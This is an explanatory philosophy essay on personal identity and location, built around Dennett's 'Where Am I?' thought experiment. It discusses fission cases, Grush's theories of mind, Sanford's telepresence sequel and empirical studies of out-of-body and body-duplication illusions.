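# Personal identity when senses, body and brain are in different places

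## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Personal identity is the area of philosophy that asks what a person is and what it takes for someone to go on existing. Philosophers have long tested their answers on invented cases. In the 1690s John Locke imagined the soul of a prince, with all its memories, entering the body of a cobbler. In some modern cases, a person's brain, body and senses are in different places.

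Suppose surgeons have moved a woman's brain to a tank in Lyon. At every nerve they cut, they fitted one tiny radio to the brain and another to the stump in her skull, so signals that used to run along the nerve now travel by radio. Her body is now in Geneva. The woman, Vera, sees the lake there through her body's eyes, and when she decides to pick up her coffee, the hand in Geneva closes round the cup. A remote link is a connection like this one, which carries every signal between a brain and a body across a distance. *Where Am I?* (1978), by Daniel Dennett, tells the best-known story of this kind, with Dennett himself as the patient.

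Someone who asks what has happened to Vera could mean at least four things. The simplest is whether she is in the tank, at the café table, in both places, or nowhere in particular.

Another question is how many subjects the story contains. A subject is whoever has a given set of experiences, which leaves open whether a subject is a whole person. One brain and one body seem to make one subject. The number is less clear if the surgeons had grown an exact duplicate of Vera's brain and linked it to the same body, so that both brains received every sight and sound. Eric Olson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, calls the question of how many there are the population question. Philosophers dispute even the natural answer, which is to count human organisms and conclude that there are eight billion people.

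Suppose the radios fail for good. Doctors in Geneva put a donor's brain into the empty skull, and doctors in Lyon give Vera's brain a new body. Two people wake up. Which of them, if either, is Vera? Olson calls this the persistence question and separates it from the question of how we find out who is who. A court may rightly conclude from fingerprints that you are the thief, but having your fingerprints is not what makes someone you, since you could survive without fingers.

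Last, does it matter to Vera, from a purely selfish point of view, whether one of those two people is her? In Olson's example, surgeons are about to put your brain into someone else's head, and the person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of you pays a large sum beforehand. Most people would say that whoever is going to be that person has a selfish reason to pay. Some philosophers reply that identity is irrelevant, and that you should care about some other relation between you and the person who wakes up.

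An answer to one of these questions rarely settles the others. Two people can agree that there is exactly one Vera and that she survived the surgery, but disagree about whether she is in Lyon.

### Identity, continuity and the case of A, B and C

The questions about Vera concern numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Qualitative identity means being alike in every relevant respect. Two copies of this morning's newspaper are qualitatively identical but numerically two. Vera at eight is very unlike Vera at forty, yet they are numerically one person. Northoff and Wagner's *Personal Identity and Brain Identity* (2017) gives the example of Jane, whose religious conversion changes both her personality and her looks. Friends may say that she is a different person now, but Jane can only have changed if she still exists. Two brains that match neuron for neuron are still two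 brains, which will be important when both are running one body.

Numerical identity is symmetric, so if x is y, then y is x. It is also transitive, so if x is y and y is z, then x is z. A theory of personal identity that breaks either rule is wrong, however well it fits our intuitions about particular cases.

People often credit Locke with a simple theory: a past person is you if, and only if, you can remember their experiences. Olson imagines a student who pays a fine for overdue library books. In middle age, now a lawyer, she remembers paying it. As an old woman she remembers her legal career but has forgotten the fine and the rest of her youth. By the memory test, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman. This is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A must be C.

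The usual fix is to replace memory with psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character. Each link is causal, in that the later person has her present mental states largely because of the earlier person's. On this view, the old woman can be the same person as the student without remembering the fine, so long as a chain of such links connects them. Beliefs also help, because they last through dreamless sleep, when there is nothing to remember.

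Another objection to the memory theory was that it is circular. I can only remember my own experiences, so to know that a memory is genuine I must already know that the experience was mine. Sydney Shoemaker and others answered with the notion of quasi-memory, an apparent memory caused in the right way by a past experience, which may have been someone else's.

None of this stops a chain from forking. Suppose surgeons take out A's cerebrum, the upper part of the brain that does most of the mental work, and put one half into each of two bodies with empty skulls. Call the people who wake up B and C. Each seems to remember A's childhood and means to carry out A's plans. The argument then goes like this:

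1. B is psychologically continuous with A, and so is C.
2. Suppose that continuity is enough for identity. Then A is B, and A is C.
3. Identity runs both ways and is transitive, so B is C.
4. But B and C are two people. B can be asleep in Lyon while C is swimming in Geneva.

The supposition in step 2 therefore has to go. Identity is a one-to-one relation, and psychological continuity can be one-to-many.

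David Wiggins devised the case, and Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) made it famous. It is partly realistic, because surgeons sometimes remove a whole hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, even the left one, which controls speech, and the patients survive. So if B had woken up and C's half had died during surgery, most of us would say that A had survived. Parfit asks how a "double success" could be a failure if C wakes up too.

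Many defenders of psychological continuity reply by adding a rule against branching: a later person is you only if she is continuous with you and nobody else is at that time. A then ceases to exist if both half-brain transplants succeed, and survives if only one does. This is consistent, but it makes A's survival through one transplant depend on whether the other fails. Worse, if copying a brain's whole state into another brain counts as continuity, then making such a copy would kill you even if it left your own brain and body unharmed.

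The other reply, which David Lewis defended, is that B and C were both there from the start. Before the operation they shared a body and all their thoughts, as two roads can share a stretch before they part. This view keeps every rule of identity, but it makes the number of people in the room today depend on what surgeons do next year. Parfit concluded that A's relation to B and to C contains everything worth wanting in survival, whether or not it amounts to identity.

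Philosophers call it fission when one person's mental life continues in two people, and fusion when two people's mental lives continue in one. The same logic of identity applies to both. If D inherits the minds of both B and C, and inheriting a mind is enough for identity, then B and C were the same person all along, even if they had never met.

### Streams of consciousness

Continuity can hold across years and through sleep. The experiences someone is having now are more closely tied. *Co-consciousness*, Tim Bayne's review of a book by Barry Dainton, gives the example of someone who feels a pain in her foot while listening to music. She experiences the pain and the music together, and two experiences had together in this way are co-conscious. Similarity alone does not make experiences co-conscious, since two people with matching headaches have separate headaches and do not feel each other's.

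A stream of consciousness is a series of experiences in which each moment is felt together with the next and leads into it. Remembering earlier moments is not enough to make a stream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) illustrates this with a five-note melody. A listener at the last note hears a tune because the earlier notes are still present to her as just past. If she only recalled them while hearing the last note, she would hear a chord.

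In these terms, a divided mind would have two streams of consciousness at once, with the experiences within each stream co-conscious and none co-conscious between the two. Whether that makes two subjects is a further question, as is whether one unbroken stream guarantees one person. Kant thought an unbroken stream did not guarantee this, since one subject might pass its thoughts on to the next.

### What counts as one mind

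Grush (2016), in *Some puzzles concerning relations between minds, brains, and bodies*, sorts theories of mind into three broad families that imply different conclusions about Vera.

On a brain-based view, a mind is, or essentially depends on, a particular living brain. Grush places John Searle in this group. Searle holds that consciousness comes from the causal powers of biological brains, so a machine could process information exactly as Vera's brain does and have no mind. Thomas Nagel wrote "I am my brain" and compared the term "personal identity" to "gold", a word people used long before chemists found out what makes something gold. Most people who hold a brain-based view will count one mind for each working brain and say that Vera is in Lyon, under a very thorough illusion of being in Geneva.

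Functionalists hold that a mind is a pattern of causal roles, whatever it is made of. Grush borrows the old example of a soda machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. It needs two states, one for "nothing paid yet" and one for "a nickel paid", and either gears or a chip can provide them. If the manufacturer fits two chips in parallel as a precaution, there is still one machine, because there is one coin slot and one bin. By the same reasoning, a strict functionalist counts one mind for each working pattern with its own inputs and outputs. Other functionalists let the hardware affect the count. On the usual answer, Vera is wherever the hardware is, which may be Lyon alone or Lyon and Geneva together.

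Finally, on a content-based view, the contents of a story or model define a self, and the brain only produces that story. Dennett calls the self a "center of narrative gravity". Grush compares the mind and its machinery to Prince Hamlet and the printed copies of *Hamlet*, since the prince is not located where the copies are. One story about one life makes one self, however many brains produce it. On this view, Vera is in Geneva, because nearly everything she thinks about "here" is about the café table. Grush leans towards this family of views, though he says that his paper is not an argument for it.

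Two other positions will come up occasionally. Animalists hold that a person is a human organism, which lasts as long as its vital functions do, with or without its memories. On this view, if your brain were transplanted, you would stay behind without it, just as you would stay behind without your liver after a liver transplant. On the soul view, a person is, or has as an essential part, something immaterial. Madden notes in *Personal Identity and the Self* (2024) that the organism and brain views are central to the debate, while Descartes's version of the soul view no longer is. Grush groups dualists who tie each soul to one brain with those who hold brain-based views, since both will give the same answers in cases like Vera's.

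### The quarrel over far-fetched cases

In real people, the brain, body, memories and point of view (the place from which a subject perceives and acts) stay together, so ordinary life almost never forces a choice between the theories. This is the main reason for using invented cases, which can separate these four things.

Kathleen Wilkes argued in *Real People* (1988) that thought experiments about persons get philosophers nowhere. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (Muñoz-Corcuera, 2017) sets out her case in detail. She objects that a proper experiment changes one thing and keeps the background fixed, which stories about persons fail to do. If people could split like amoebas, a university might double in size within days, and we don't know what else about that society would be different. Readers fill in the missing details in their own ways, so nobody can tell whether a verdict came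 from the split or from the details they added.

Wilkes also posed a dilemma about imagined hemisphere transplants. The operation is biologically impossible in the world as we know it. If we imagine it in some other world, "fantasy is fine to read", but we know too little about that world to say what we would call anything in it. She advised philosophers to study puzzling real cases instead.

Some evidence supports her view. Bernard Williams showed in 1970 that slightly changing how a body-swap story is told can change a reader's view of who ends up in which body. In *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?*, Meier (2022) judges such stories by the standards of laboratory experiments (objectivity, reliability and validity) and finds that those furthest from the actual world have been strikingly ineffective.

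Grush's defence is a comparison with physics. A theory that holds in a wider range of circumstances than another is more fundamental. The strangeness of speeds near that of light is no reason to prefer Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. Likewise, a theory of minds that works only while brains are in skulls covers only a special case. He adds that most of his cases break no law of nature, except possibly those in which signals travel back in time.

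The comparison is good up to a point. Physicists could measure what happens at high speeds, and the measurements contradicted Newton's theory. Nobody can measure how many subjects two brains with one body make, so the extreme case shows only what the theories imply and how readers feel about it. Wilkes and Williams give us reason to distrust those feelings. The implications are more reliable. It follows from the definitions that continuity can fork while identity cannot, whether or not any surgeon could carry out the operation.

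Simon Beck takes a similar view in *Transplant Thought-Experiments* (2014). He argues that a far-fetched case can count against a theory by exposing an inconsistency in it, but cannot support a rival theory. Muñoz-Corcuera thinks Beck misreads Wilkes, who demanded a full background in order to isolate the variable under test, not to learn how people in the imagined world would talk. That reading of Wilkes seems right, but Beck's restriction is still sensible advice, because filling in the background differently does not remove an inconsistency in a theory.

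## A brain in Houston running a body in Tulsa

Vera's story is a simplified version of one Dennett first improvised at Vassar College in 1976. He credited the idea of a brain kept alive in a laboratory to a short passage by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. In Dennett's version, the brain still runs its own body, and the narrator has to work out where he is.

### The operation and the mission

Pentagon officials ask the narrator to recover an atomic warhead stuck about a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma. It gives off a new kind of radiation that damages brain tissue and, they believe, nothing else. So his brain has to stay in a life-support vat in Houston while his body goes down to the warhead. Surgeons link the two by radio, as Vera's did, and tell him to think of it as "a mere stretching of the nerves". They reason that moving his brain an inch inside his skull wouldn't change his mind, and the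 radio links only stretch the nerves further.

He wakes up and asks where he is, and a nurse tells him he is in Houston. This is true of both his brain and his body, which hasn't left yet. He then goes to see his brain, which is floating in what looks like ginger ale. To check that it is his, he turns off its output transmitter, and his body slumps into the technicians' arms until one of them turns the transmitter back on.

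The narrator is a physicalist, someone who holds that everything about a person is physical, and he is sure that his thoughts happen in his brain. So as he sits on a folding chair and stares at the vat, he feels he ought to be thinking "here I am, in the vat, being stared at by my own eyes", but he can't. He can think "the sun is shining over there" five times in a row and mean a corner of the lab, the hospital lawn, Houston, Mars and Jupiter in turn. When he thinks "here", though, he always means the place where the chair is. Either he now has a false thought every time he thinks "here", or a person need not be where his brain is. To keep track, he names the brain Yorick and the body Hamlet, and keeps "Dennett" for himself.

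Hamlet goes to Tulsa, finds the warhead and starts work with a cutting torch. Then the radio links begin to fail. The narrator goes deaf, loses his speech and the use of his right hand, and goes blind. He still thinks he is trapped in a hole in Oklahoma. When the last link breaks, it takes him several anxious minutes to realise that he is a disembodied brain in Houston. He can now easily think himself into the vat, which he couldn't do when he was looking straight at it, but he has to make an effort to imagine himself in Tulsa.

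He panics, but without a pounding heart or tingling arms. The technicians sedate him, then wake him by playing a Brahms piano trio straight into his auditory nerve. He sleeps for most of a year and wakes up with a new body, which his old brain runs from the same vat. (The rest of the story concerns a computer duplicate of the brain.)

### The narrator's four answers

Dennett first suggests that he is wherever his body, Hamlet, is, but he rejects this because of thought experiments about brain transplants. If Tom and Dick swap brains, the man with Dick's old body will say that he is Tom and will know everything about Tom's life. In a brain transplant you want to be the donor, so a person can be separated from his body.

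An animalist would say instead that the narrator went to Tulsa and left an organ behind. The animalist also has to say that when the last link broke, the narrator was still lying under Tulsa, while something in Houston was thinking his thoughts and feeling his panic. Most people will find this very hard to believe, but it is consistent. The transplant stories refute the first answer only for those who already think that Tom goes with his brain.

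The next candidate is that the narrator is wherever Yorick is. He objects that he is obviously outside the vat, planning lunch, but admits that this begs the question. So he tries a legal argument. Suppose he flies to California and robs a bank. Should he be tried in California, where the robbery took place, or in Texas, where his brain is? Suppose he is convicted, and Texas locks up Yorick but lets Hamlet take a boat to Rio. He would consider himself a free man. A prison sentence is supposed to imprison the person, and locking up Yorick wouldn't do that, so he concludes that he is not where Yorick is.

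The argument shows that the things prison takes away, such as walking about and seeing friends, depend on where the body is. It doesn't follow that the person is there too. Suppose a paralysed woman lies in bed in Paris and does everything through a robot in Rome. If the police impound the robot, she loses almost everything that a prisoner loses, but she is still in Paris. Where to hold the trial doesn't settle much either, because people can commit crimes at a distance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dennett*, a handout from a philosophy course, asks whether the Houston team could give the narrator an alibi by testifying that he was in Texas during the robbery. If he is where his brain is, their testimony would be true, but it wouldn't help him. An alibi works because people can't normally rob a bank from another state, and the radio link makes that possible.

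The third answer is that he is wherever he thinks he is. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could be wrong about their location, but people do get lost. The narrator replies that even someone lost in the woods knows that they are "right here", with their own body. He is talking about the place a person's point of view is from, whatever they believe about its position on the map.

But points of view can mislead. Audiences for Cinerama, an early widescreen film system, shrieked and twisted in their seats at the roller-coaster footage, though they were still in the cinema. Workers who use mechanical hands to handle dangerous materials in an isolation chamber can feel how heavy and slippery the containers are. With some effort they can switch between seeming to be inside the chamber and outside it, but it would be far-fetched to say that they travel back and forth. If their shift in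 point of view is an illusion, the narrator needs a reason to think that his own is different.

On the helicopter to Tulsa he settles on a fourth answer, that he is in two places. Just as a person can stand with one foot in Connecticut and the other in Rhode Island, he has his brain in one state and his body in another. The more he thinks about this answer, the truer and less interesting it seems. He still feels that "I and not merely most of me" was going down the hole, and the fourth answer doesn't capture that feeling because it only lists where his parts are.

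### What the link has to carry

All four answers assume that the narrator's mind survives the operation. Grush argues for this assumption with a more carefully engineered version of the case, whose subject he calls Airhead. At each cut, a detector picks up the chemical that a nerve cell releases when it fires, and a receiver on the other side releases the same chemical onto the next cell. Grush compares this to a telephone, which puts an extra step between a speaker's mouth and a listener's ear.

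Airhead's link also carries influences that don't travel along nerves. If body temperature matters to the brain, sensors in the body can adjust the temperature of the vat, and a long enough walk in the desert will make Airhead faint. If alcohol matters, the vat can release some whenever the body's blood contains it. Dennett's narrator lacks these connections, so he can drink as much as he likes without getting drunk, and when aspirin doesn't work he has to ask Houston to put codeine in the vat.

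Grush's mind-preservation hypothesis is that this kind of link leaves the mind unchanged. His weaker hypothesis is that it leaves outward behaviour unchanged, which is hard to deny because all the physical causes of behaviour are still operating. If the body behaved normally but nobody was having any experiences, only the weaker hypothesis would be true.

Grush supports the stronger hypothesis by arguing that nearly everything philosophers have thought a mind needs is still there. The brain consists of living neurons with the same evolutionary history as before. The things in front of the body still cause its perceptions. The brain and body still affect each other in all the ways they did before. The only changes are that the brain and body no longer touch and that each causal chain has an extra link. He can't recall anyone claiming that either change matters, except perhaps people who think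 that minds depend on quantum entanglement.

This conclusion seems right to me, but it covers only an ideal link, because whenever a critic names an influence that the link leaves out, Grush adds it to the link. A real link would probably leave something out.

Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) raise a more serious challenge in *Embodiment or Envatment?* by asking what a vat would have to do. A brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. Its needs change from moment to moment with its own activity, so a steady drip of nutrients would kill it. It gets its sugar partly by prompting the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenaline, so the vat would also have to do the job of those glands. Some neuroscientists, including Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, also think our basic sense of self comes from the brain's constant monitoring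 and regulation of the body.

Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a working vat and the brain inside it would have to regulate each other. The vat would then be a substitute body, and so "no vat at all". They propose assuming, until evidence shows otherwise, that a whole living system, rather than a brain alone, suffices for consciousness.

Grush replies that this applies only to a brain that has lost contact with its body. He thinks his opponents wrongly infer that if an isolated brain couldn't work normally, Airhead's couldn't either, even though Airhead's brain and body still affect each other in every way they used to.

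I think Grush is right about Airhead, but Dennett's original story is more open to objection. Its radios replace only nerves, so Hamlet's hormones never reach Yorick, and equipment in Houston has to replace them. By Cosmelli and Thompson's reasoning, the narrator has two bodies, one in Houston that keeps him alive and one that he sees and walks with. When the last link fails, he becomes the isolated brain they discuss, and he can panic only because the vat is a good enough body.

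Grush presumes that people who think a mind consists of brain, body and perhaps surroundings will say that Airhead's mind is in two places, which is the narrator's fourth answer. Cosmelli and Thompson's evidence doesn't quite establish that answer. It shows that the brain and the systems that regulate it are very hard to vary separately, but not that both are parts of the experience rather than one being a cause of it. Cosmelli and Thompson themselves say that nobody yet knows how to make that distinction.

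### Playing at being there

If the link does preserve the mind, Grush's content-based view puts Airhead where his body is, as it put Vera in Geneva, because his perceptions come from there and his actions take effect there. His "here" and "there" thoughts are very detailed, down to which way to step to avoid dog mess on the path. They are also about the particular things that cause them. Someone with indistinguishable experiences on a duplicate Earth would therefore be located there, since his thoughts would be about the objects on that Earth.

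An obvious objection is that perceiving a place as "here" can't be enough to put you there. If you sit in downtown San Diego between two screens showing live pictures of two university buildings several miles away, you don't move to the campus, even if you briefly forget that you are looking at screens.

Grush answers with a 1982 example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A man on a ship watches television pictures from a remotely controlled submarine on the sea bed, and soon finds himself saying "Here it's mucky". Evans then gives the submarine mechanical limbs and an engine, and supposes that the man is highly trained and can't hear or smell anything on the ship. The man will be even more inclined to say "here" about the sea bed, but Evans still thinks he is only playing at being there. He is really in the ship, and "everything in his thinking points" to this. For instance, he remembers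 boarding, and he knows he will go up on deck when his shift ends.

Evans then supposes that the man never moves, that the ship matters less and less to him, and perhaps that surgeons alter him until it makes sense to call the submarine his body. The centre of his world is now on the sea bed, and if a voice from the ship reaches him, he thinks that someone is whispering "somewhere up there". Evans didn't insist that this version was coherent, but Grush accepts it. Grush imagines a woman who has roamed the Pacific as a submarine for years and has lost interest in whatever is left of her on the ship, and he thinks that she is where the submarine is.

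On this account, whether a person is somewhere or only playing at being there depends on the rest of their thinking. This explains why the workers with mechanical hands stay outside the chamber, since nearly everything else they believe and plan places them outside it. The narrator on his folding chair is different because, apart from knowing where his brain is, all his thinking is about the lab outside the vat.

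One problem with the account is that it ignores danger. Grush notes that shooting Airhead in the head would be painful and inconvenient but wouldn't kill him, whereas anyone who found the vat could. Similarly, the submarine woman would survive the loss of the submarine but not of the ship. Normally the place you act from is also the place where you can be killed, and it is hard to say why only the first should determine where you are. A content-based theorist can reply that we all depend on distant things. Someone on a heart pump may die if a power station fails, and nobody thinks that he is in the power station. That seems a fair reply about the ship's engine room, but it's less convincing about the brain, which does Airhead's thinking.

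### Sanford's robot

The philosopher David Sanford wrote a sequel, "Where Was I?", in which no one's brain is removed. In the Turkish text, *Ben Neredeydim?*, Sanford reports that the scientists were wrong about the radiation. It destroyed Hamlet's ears first, and eyes couldn't have withstood much of it either. The scientists would have done better to leave the ears and eyes attached to the brain in Houston, fit them with headphones and small video screens, and send microphones and cameras to Tulsa. Sanford's engineers go further, keeping the whole man in Houston and sending a robot to Tulsa.

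Sanford wears headphones, video screens that follow his eye movements, and a thin film over his skin. When the robot strokes a wet puppy, the film stimulates his nerves as if he were stroking it. Another layer makes the robot copy his movements and makes him feel any resistance its limbs meet. He uses his first name, David, for the body in Houston and his middle name, Hawley, for the robot. He can't identify with David any more than Dennett's narrator could with Yorick. He knows that he is in the laboratory, but it seems to him that he is where the robot is.

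The engineers turn out to have three robots, and they begin switching him from one to another while he is awake. He plays tag with the two people who hold up the idle robots. Each time they switch him, he seems to jump across the room without passing through the space between.

During the debriefing, he watches in a mirror as technicians peel off the robot's outer layers, and he sees himself underneath. Forty-eight hours earlier, while he slept, they had put the cameras, microphones and outer skin directly over his own equipment. For two days he had been walking around in a robot costume, thinking it was one of the robots he controlled from a distance. When they take the screens away from his eyes, what he sees doesn't change.

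If we go by his body, Sanford's impression of where he was was wrong while the robot was in Tulsa and right while he was in the costume, even though the impression was the same in both cases. This counts against any rule that people are wherever they seem to themselves to be, unless its defenders accept that Sanford really did go to Tulsa.

Sanford's improvements also make it harder to treat the two stories differently. Dennett's narrator has only his brain in Houston, and many readers feel that he is in Tulsa. Sanford has his whole body in Houston, and most would say that he is there. Between these cases are people who keep their ears in Houston, or their ears and eyes, or everything except their arms. If the narrator is in Tulsa and Sanford is in Houston, then somewhere along this series, leaving one more body part in Houston moves the person several hundred miles. This problem doesn't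 arise if people are where their brains are, which is always Houston, or where their points of view are, which is always Tulsa. Anyone who relies on intuitions about each case has to identify the body part that makes the difference.

Sanford's equipment is less far-fetched than Dennett's. In an afterword to the story, Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who called this kind of technology "telepresence". In an early example Minsky described, an engineer named Steve Moulton put a television camera on the roof of a building and linked it to a helmet so that it turned with the wearer's head. Wearers felt that they were on the roof looking out over Philadelphia, and found it unsettling to lean forward.

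### Did anything travel from Tulsa to Houston?

When his last link fails, Dennett's narrator thinks he has found a proof of the soul that a physicalist would have to accept. He has just moved from Tulsa to Houston at the speed of light without any increase in mass. He reasons that whatever moved had no mass, so it must have been his soul or mind. He adds that we should be suspicious of sudden revelations like this one.

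The proof needs him to be in Tulsa just before the link fails and in Houston just after, and none of his four answers gives him both:

- If he is where his body is, he is still in Tulsa.
- If he is where his brain is, he was in Houston all along.
- If he was in both places, he has lost a large part of himself, and the rest is where it always was. Someone with a foot in each of two states doesn't travel anywhere by losing a foot.
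- If he is where his point of view is, he was in Tulsa. But he can no longer see, hear or feel anything, so he has no point of view in Houston. Grush describes a similar subject who loses his body as being in "a sort of disembodied limbo".

He places himself in Houston because he remembers that his brain is there. If the technicians had secretly driven the vat to Dallas that morning, he would have felt just as strongly that he was in Houston. So the journey results from a change in how he locates himself, from his point of view at the start to his brain at the end.

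Someone could defend the mixed rule that people are wherever their point of view is until they lose it, and after that wherever their brain is. The narrator would then have changed location, but nothing need have travelled. The MIT handout compares his case to a treaty that changes the "location" of a country, which can happen without anyone moving any land. Relativity limits how fast matter, energy and signals can go, but the only thing that went from Tulsa to Houston was an ordinary radio signal, which took a few thousandths of a second and so stayed within that limit. However, as the handout points out, a country is partly an abstract thing, and the narrator may not want to think of himself that way.

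The philosopher Jenann Ismael, in *What Am I?*, is willing to accept something like that consequence. She was a confirmed physicalist when she first read Dennett's story, and it shook her. We know where every brain and body in the story is at each moment, and where the narrator's senses get their information. There seems to be no further fact to discover, yet his question still seems to need an answer. None of the physical objects looks like the thing he calls "I". One response is that "I" names an immaterial soul. Another, which she attributes to Dennett, is that the self is a useful fiction.

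Ismael rejects both. On her account, a brain has to sort out which changes in its sensory input come from the world and which come from its own movements. A table looks different from the front and from the side, and to work out that the table hasn't changed, the brain has to keep track of the position from which it sees the table. In this way it builds up an idea of the world and an idea of a subject who perceives it, both at once. A self is the subject of such a point of view. Once we have the two ideas, we can combine them however we like, and imagine a single subject who sees the world from Tulsa and then from a hospital bed. When a film cuts from one camera to another, the point of view changes but nothing travels between the two positions. In the same way, only the point of view jumps in Dennett's story.

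I think this explains well why the story is so easy to follow from the inside, and why that ease tells us so little about souls. But it doesn't settle where the narrator is. Ismael doesn't think we can simply locate people at their points of view, since the right connections could put anyone's point of view on a coal miner's helmet while they sat at home. She also asks what would happen if someone's sight came from one place and their touch from another. Sanford describes a somewhat similar experiment, in which two cameras on opposite walls of a room feed one man's eyes. After some practice he can see all the sides of a solid cube at once, so there may be no single place he is looking from.

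## Experiments that shift where people feel they are

Moulton's rooftop camera relocated only its wearer's sight, while Sanford's imaginary equipment relocated touch as well. Psychologists have combined a camera view with matching touch in real experiments, and this can shift where fully awake people feel they are.

The method comes from the rubber hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen published in 1998. You sit with one hand hidden and a rubber hand in view, and an experimenter strokes both with paintbrushes in the same rhythm. Many people come to feel the strokes on the rubber hand and to feel that the hand is theirs. The effect largely disappears if the brushes are out of time. The usual explanation is that the brain relies heavily on timing to work out which sights and touches have the same cause, since signals that keep arriving together usually come from one object.

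### Backwards and forwards

*The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences* (Ehrsson, 2007) extended this to the whole body. Eighteen volunteers sat wearing head-mounted displays. Two cameras, one for each eye, stood side by side two metres behind them, so the volunteers saw their own backs as someone sitting there would. The picture lagged by less than 25 milliseconds, too little to notice. Ehrsson touched each volunteer's chest, out of sight, with a plastic rod while moving another rod towards a spot just below the cameras, where the chest of a person sitting there would be.

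After two minutes the volunteers rated ten statements from −3 to +3. Three described the illusion, and seven described unrelated odd experiences, to catch people who would agree with anything. The volunteers agreed only with the three about the illusion. Some had already said things like "I was sitting over there, behind myself". Ehrsson also compared a minute of matched touches with a minute in which the two rods alternated. The statement about being located behind oneself averaged 2.1 after matched touches and 0.5 after alternating ones. On his scale 0.5 counts as unsure, so the camera view alone had produced part of the illusion.

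Ehrsson then swung a hammer at the spot below the cameras while electrodes measured how much the volunteers' fingers sweated. Twelve new volunteers sweated more after matched touches than after unmatched ones, and rated their anxiety at 4.3 out of 10 compared with 2.6. To check whether they had only learned to expect a touch whenever they saw something coming, Ehrsson touched eleven others on the real shoulder so that they saw and felt each touch at the same time. The hammer had less effect on them than it did after the illusion. The groups were small, and his tests counted only differences in the direction he had predicted, so the sweating is decent but not strong evidence.

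In the same issue of *Science*, *Video ergo sum* (Lenggenhager et al., 2007) reported nearly the same experiment with the opposite result. The experimenters also filmed volunteers from behind, but stroked their backs, which were visible in the video. The volunteers saw their own body standing in front of them, felt each stroke as they saw it land, and began to feel that they were where that body was. The experimenters then blindfolded them, moved them, and asked them to walk back to where they had been standing. The volunteers ended up too far forward, towards the body they had seen.

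Blanke and Metzinger (2009) point out in *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood* that the cameras were behind the volunteers in both studies, but Ehrsson's volunteers saw the rod approach the camera, while Lenggenhager's saw the stick touch the body ahead. Both groups felt drawn to where they saw the touch, which for Lenggenhager's volunteers was away from the point they were seeing from. Blanke and Metzinger also describe a patient who, when doctors stimulated his brain electrically, still saw the room from his body's position but felt that he was about two metres behind it.

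This raises a difficulty for the third answer Dennett's narrator gives, that he is wherever his point of view is. He assumes that people feel they are in the place they see from.

Blanke and Metzinger deny that either study produced a real out-of-body experience, in which people feel that they have left their body completely and usually see it from above. They think the volunteers' state was closer to heautoscopy, a rare neurological condition in which patients see a double of themselves and may feel that they are in their own body, in the double, or in both.

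A later experiment comes closer to the situation of the narrator on his folding chair. In *If I Were You*, Petkova and Ehrsson (2008) gave people the visual perspective of a mannequin or another person, again with matched touch. The illusion persisted even when people faced their own body and shook hands with it.

### Two bodies at once

Early attempts to make people feel that they were in two places at once were unconvincing. In one, 13 people used a joystick to drive a humanoid robot until it was looking at them, and reported feeling that they were both in the robot and in their own body. The questionnaire had no decoy statements, so some participants may have reported this only to be agreeable.

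*Duplication of the bodily self* (Guterstam, Larsson and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 20 to 30 people in each. Volunteers lay on a bed in head-mounted displays and looked down as if at their own body, but saw two identical bodies side by side, from the neck down. On the screen, a foam ball on a stick stroked both bodies while an experimenter stroked the volunteer in the same places. In the control condition, the film ran one second late.

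With matched touch, ratings of the statements about having two bodies and feeling the ball on both averaged 1.4 on the scale from −3 to +3. With the delay, they averaged −1.6. When the touch matched on only one body, people felt that they owned that one.

In the next experiment a saw slid over the legs of one of the two bodies. The volunteers sweated more after matched touch, whichever body the saw threatened. But they might have been switching rapidly between bodies, owning one at a time. Guterstam and colleagues reasoned that if so, the saw would threaten the body they did not own at that moment half the time, and the average response would fall. They measured responses as a fraction of each person's largest. When only one body was matched, a threat to it produced a response of 0.24, and a threat to the other produced 0.13. When both were matched, a threat to either produced 0.25. They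 concluded that people owned both bodies at once.

The result is some evidence against switching but doesn't rule it out. If people were switching, the average should lie halfway between 0.24 and 0.13, at about 0.19. With 30 volunteers, the experiment only just distinguished 0.25 from 0.13, so it could easily have missed a gap half that size.

Because the two bodies lay next to each other, people could feel that they had both without feeling that they were in two places. To separate the bodies, the researchers split the picture down the middle and put one body in the testing room and the other in the corridor outside. People again felt that they had two bodies, but matched touch made little difference to where they placed themselves on a map. Some said afterwards that the room had looked "weird". They had apparently merged the two halves into a single odd room and put themselves in it.

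In the last experiment, the two bodies lay on separate beds in one room, and the view switched between their eyes every 20 seconds. Beforehand, the experimenters blindfolded the volunteers, spun them round three times and secretly moved the real bed. Ratings of the statement "It felt as if I were located in two places at the same time" averaged 0.6 with matched touch and −1.5 without. On the map, where 10 meant a very strong feeling of being at a spot, ratings for the two beds averaged 6.9 with matched touch and 3.9 without.

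Guterstam and colleagues call this result preliminary and suggest that people may have felt they were in one bed at a time, then reported both when asked about the whole three minutes. That can't fully explain the result, because some trials showed only a steady view of both beds from the ceiling, without jumping between them, and ratings of the statement about being in two places still averaged 0.7 with matched touch. Volunteers in those trials may have been responding as they thought the experimenters wanted.

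### How much is suggestion?

Lush and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, tested 353 people and found that those who responded more to hypnotic suggestion also reported stronger rubber hand illusions. Their explanation is that some people can, without realising it, produce the experience a situation seems to call for. They thought full-body illusions might be affected in the same way.

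Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) disputed the finding in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*. In *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, Slater and Ehrsson (2022) reanalysed the data from the 353 people and concluded that matched signals from different senses influence the illusion more than hypnotisability or expectation does. Lush and Seth (2022) replied that participants' reports still reflect, at least partly, what they think the experimenter expects. The two sides are closer than they sound, because an effect can come mainly from matched signals and partly from expectation.

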